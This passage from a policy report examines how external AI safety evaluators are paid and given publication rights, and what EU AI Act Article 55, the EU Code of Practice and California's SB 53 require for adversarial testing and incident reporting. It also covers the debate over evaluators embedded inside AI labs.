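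Rotating testers also helps, but AI safety is a small field, and people move between its institutions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state office that receives incident reports under the law. Testers could agree not to work for a developer for a year after assessing it, although that would make recruiting them even harder.

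Payment threatens independence less if the fee is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the findings. Better still, several developers could pay into a common fund that a third party uses to hire the testers. Neither arrangement helps with access, which is probably worth more than money to a group like METR.

Publication rights should cover the first version of a finding as well as the final one. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of the version it first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to refer to the first. If it had published only the second, readers would never have learned what was wrong with the original report. Similarly, after a joint exercise on safeguards, a company that publishes only the findings that remain after repairs hides how weak its defences were when it thought they were ready.

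Developers have good reasons to redact some details, such as a jailbreak that still works. A contract could require the developer to give a reason for each redaction and to justify it again after a set date. It could also let the evaluator state how much its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay.

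Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 does not specify how often a provider must attack its model or who should do it. The Act's introduction mentions independent external testing and states that providers should "continuously assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including through monitoring after release. But the introduction only helps interpret the articles and creates no duties. A provider therefore has to keep managing the risk after launch, but could argue that this doesn't require a new red-team exercise every month.

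The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific than the EU AI Act, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

Signatories promise to monitor their riskiest models after release. As part of this, they must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Signatories may not normally block publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, but they can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

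That deadline is much stronger than the terms METR accepted at Anthropic. But it covers tests of models already on the market, and most of what METR wanted to publish was about internal research.

The Code also requires outside evaluations as part of the full risk assessment, unless the company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. For its most capable models, a company must normally update its safety report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. This is the closest the Code comes to a schedule for repeated testing, but an update need not include a new attack campaign if nothing important has changed.

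### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Ziosi describes its approach as "trust but verify". Developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

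SB 53 does not directly require adversarial testing, but it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises monthly red-team tests in its framework, skipping them could break the law. This may discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that promises less has less to comply with.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody exploits would usually not count as a critical safety incident. The law also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text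 for five years. A regulator could later check whether a redaction was justified, but neither METR nor its readers can make Anthropic allow such a check.

The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR would need some other protection, such as a contract between METR and the developer.

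| Text | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial testing | Testing after release | Joint red and blue work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with fines possible | Required for models with systemic risk | Continuing duty to manage risk, no set interval for attacks | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, binding in practice on companies that rely on it | Required, normally with outside evaluators | Monitoring, outside access and regular report updates | Not required |
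| California SB 53 | In force | Only if the company's own framework promises it | Incident reports and a yearly review of the framework | Not required |

EU law is stricter with banks in this respect, since a bank selected for a threat-led test must also hold a purple-team exercise.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for American legislation. It sets out five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic had already begun hosting METR voluntarily. Companies that signed a White House accord that autumn had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a law would make it much harder for any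 company to back out.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had criticised Amodei's earlier essay. Karpf favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

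Rules can favour large companies because compliance costs money. If hosting evaluators and preparing assessments cost $10 million a year, this would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 20% for one earning $50 million. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the smaller company. Even with such a threshold, speed limits that applied equally to every large developer could preserve the leader's advantage. The charge of capture is therefore weaker against resident evaluators than against the rest of the plan, provided that companies don't choose which evaluators they host.

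In September, Amodei compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has the authority of the state, while METR has only the authority Anthropic grants it. The test manager in a European bank test has state authority and can declare the whole test invalid if the bank breaks the rules. METR can publish a complaint, but Anthropic doesn't need its approval to release a model.

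A test manager judges only whether the test followed the rules and has no veto over the bank's business. Legislators could give an AI test manager the same limited role, certifying that testers had enough time, the access the company had promised and the version that the public would use. For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards. An official in this role could have refused to certify the test until OpenAI let AISI repeat it.
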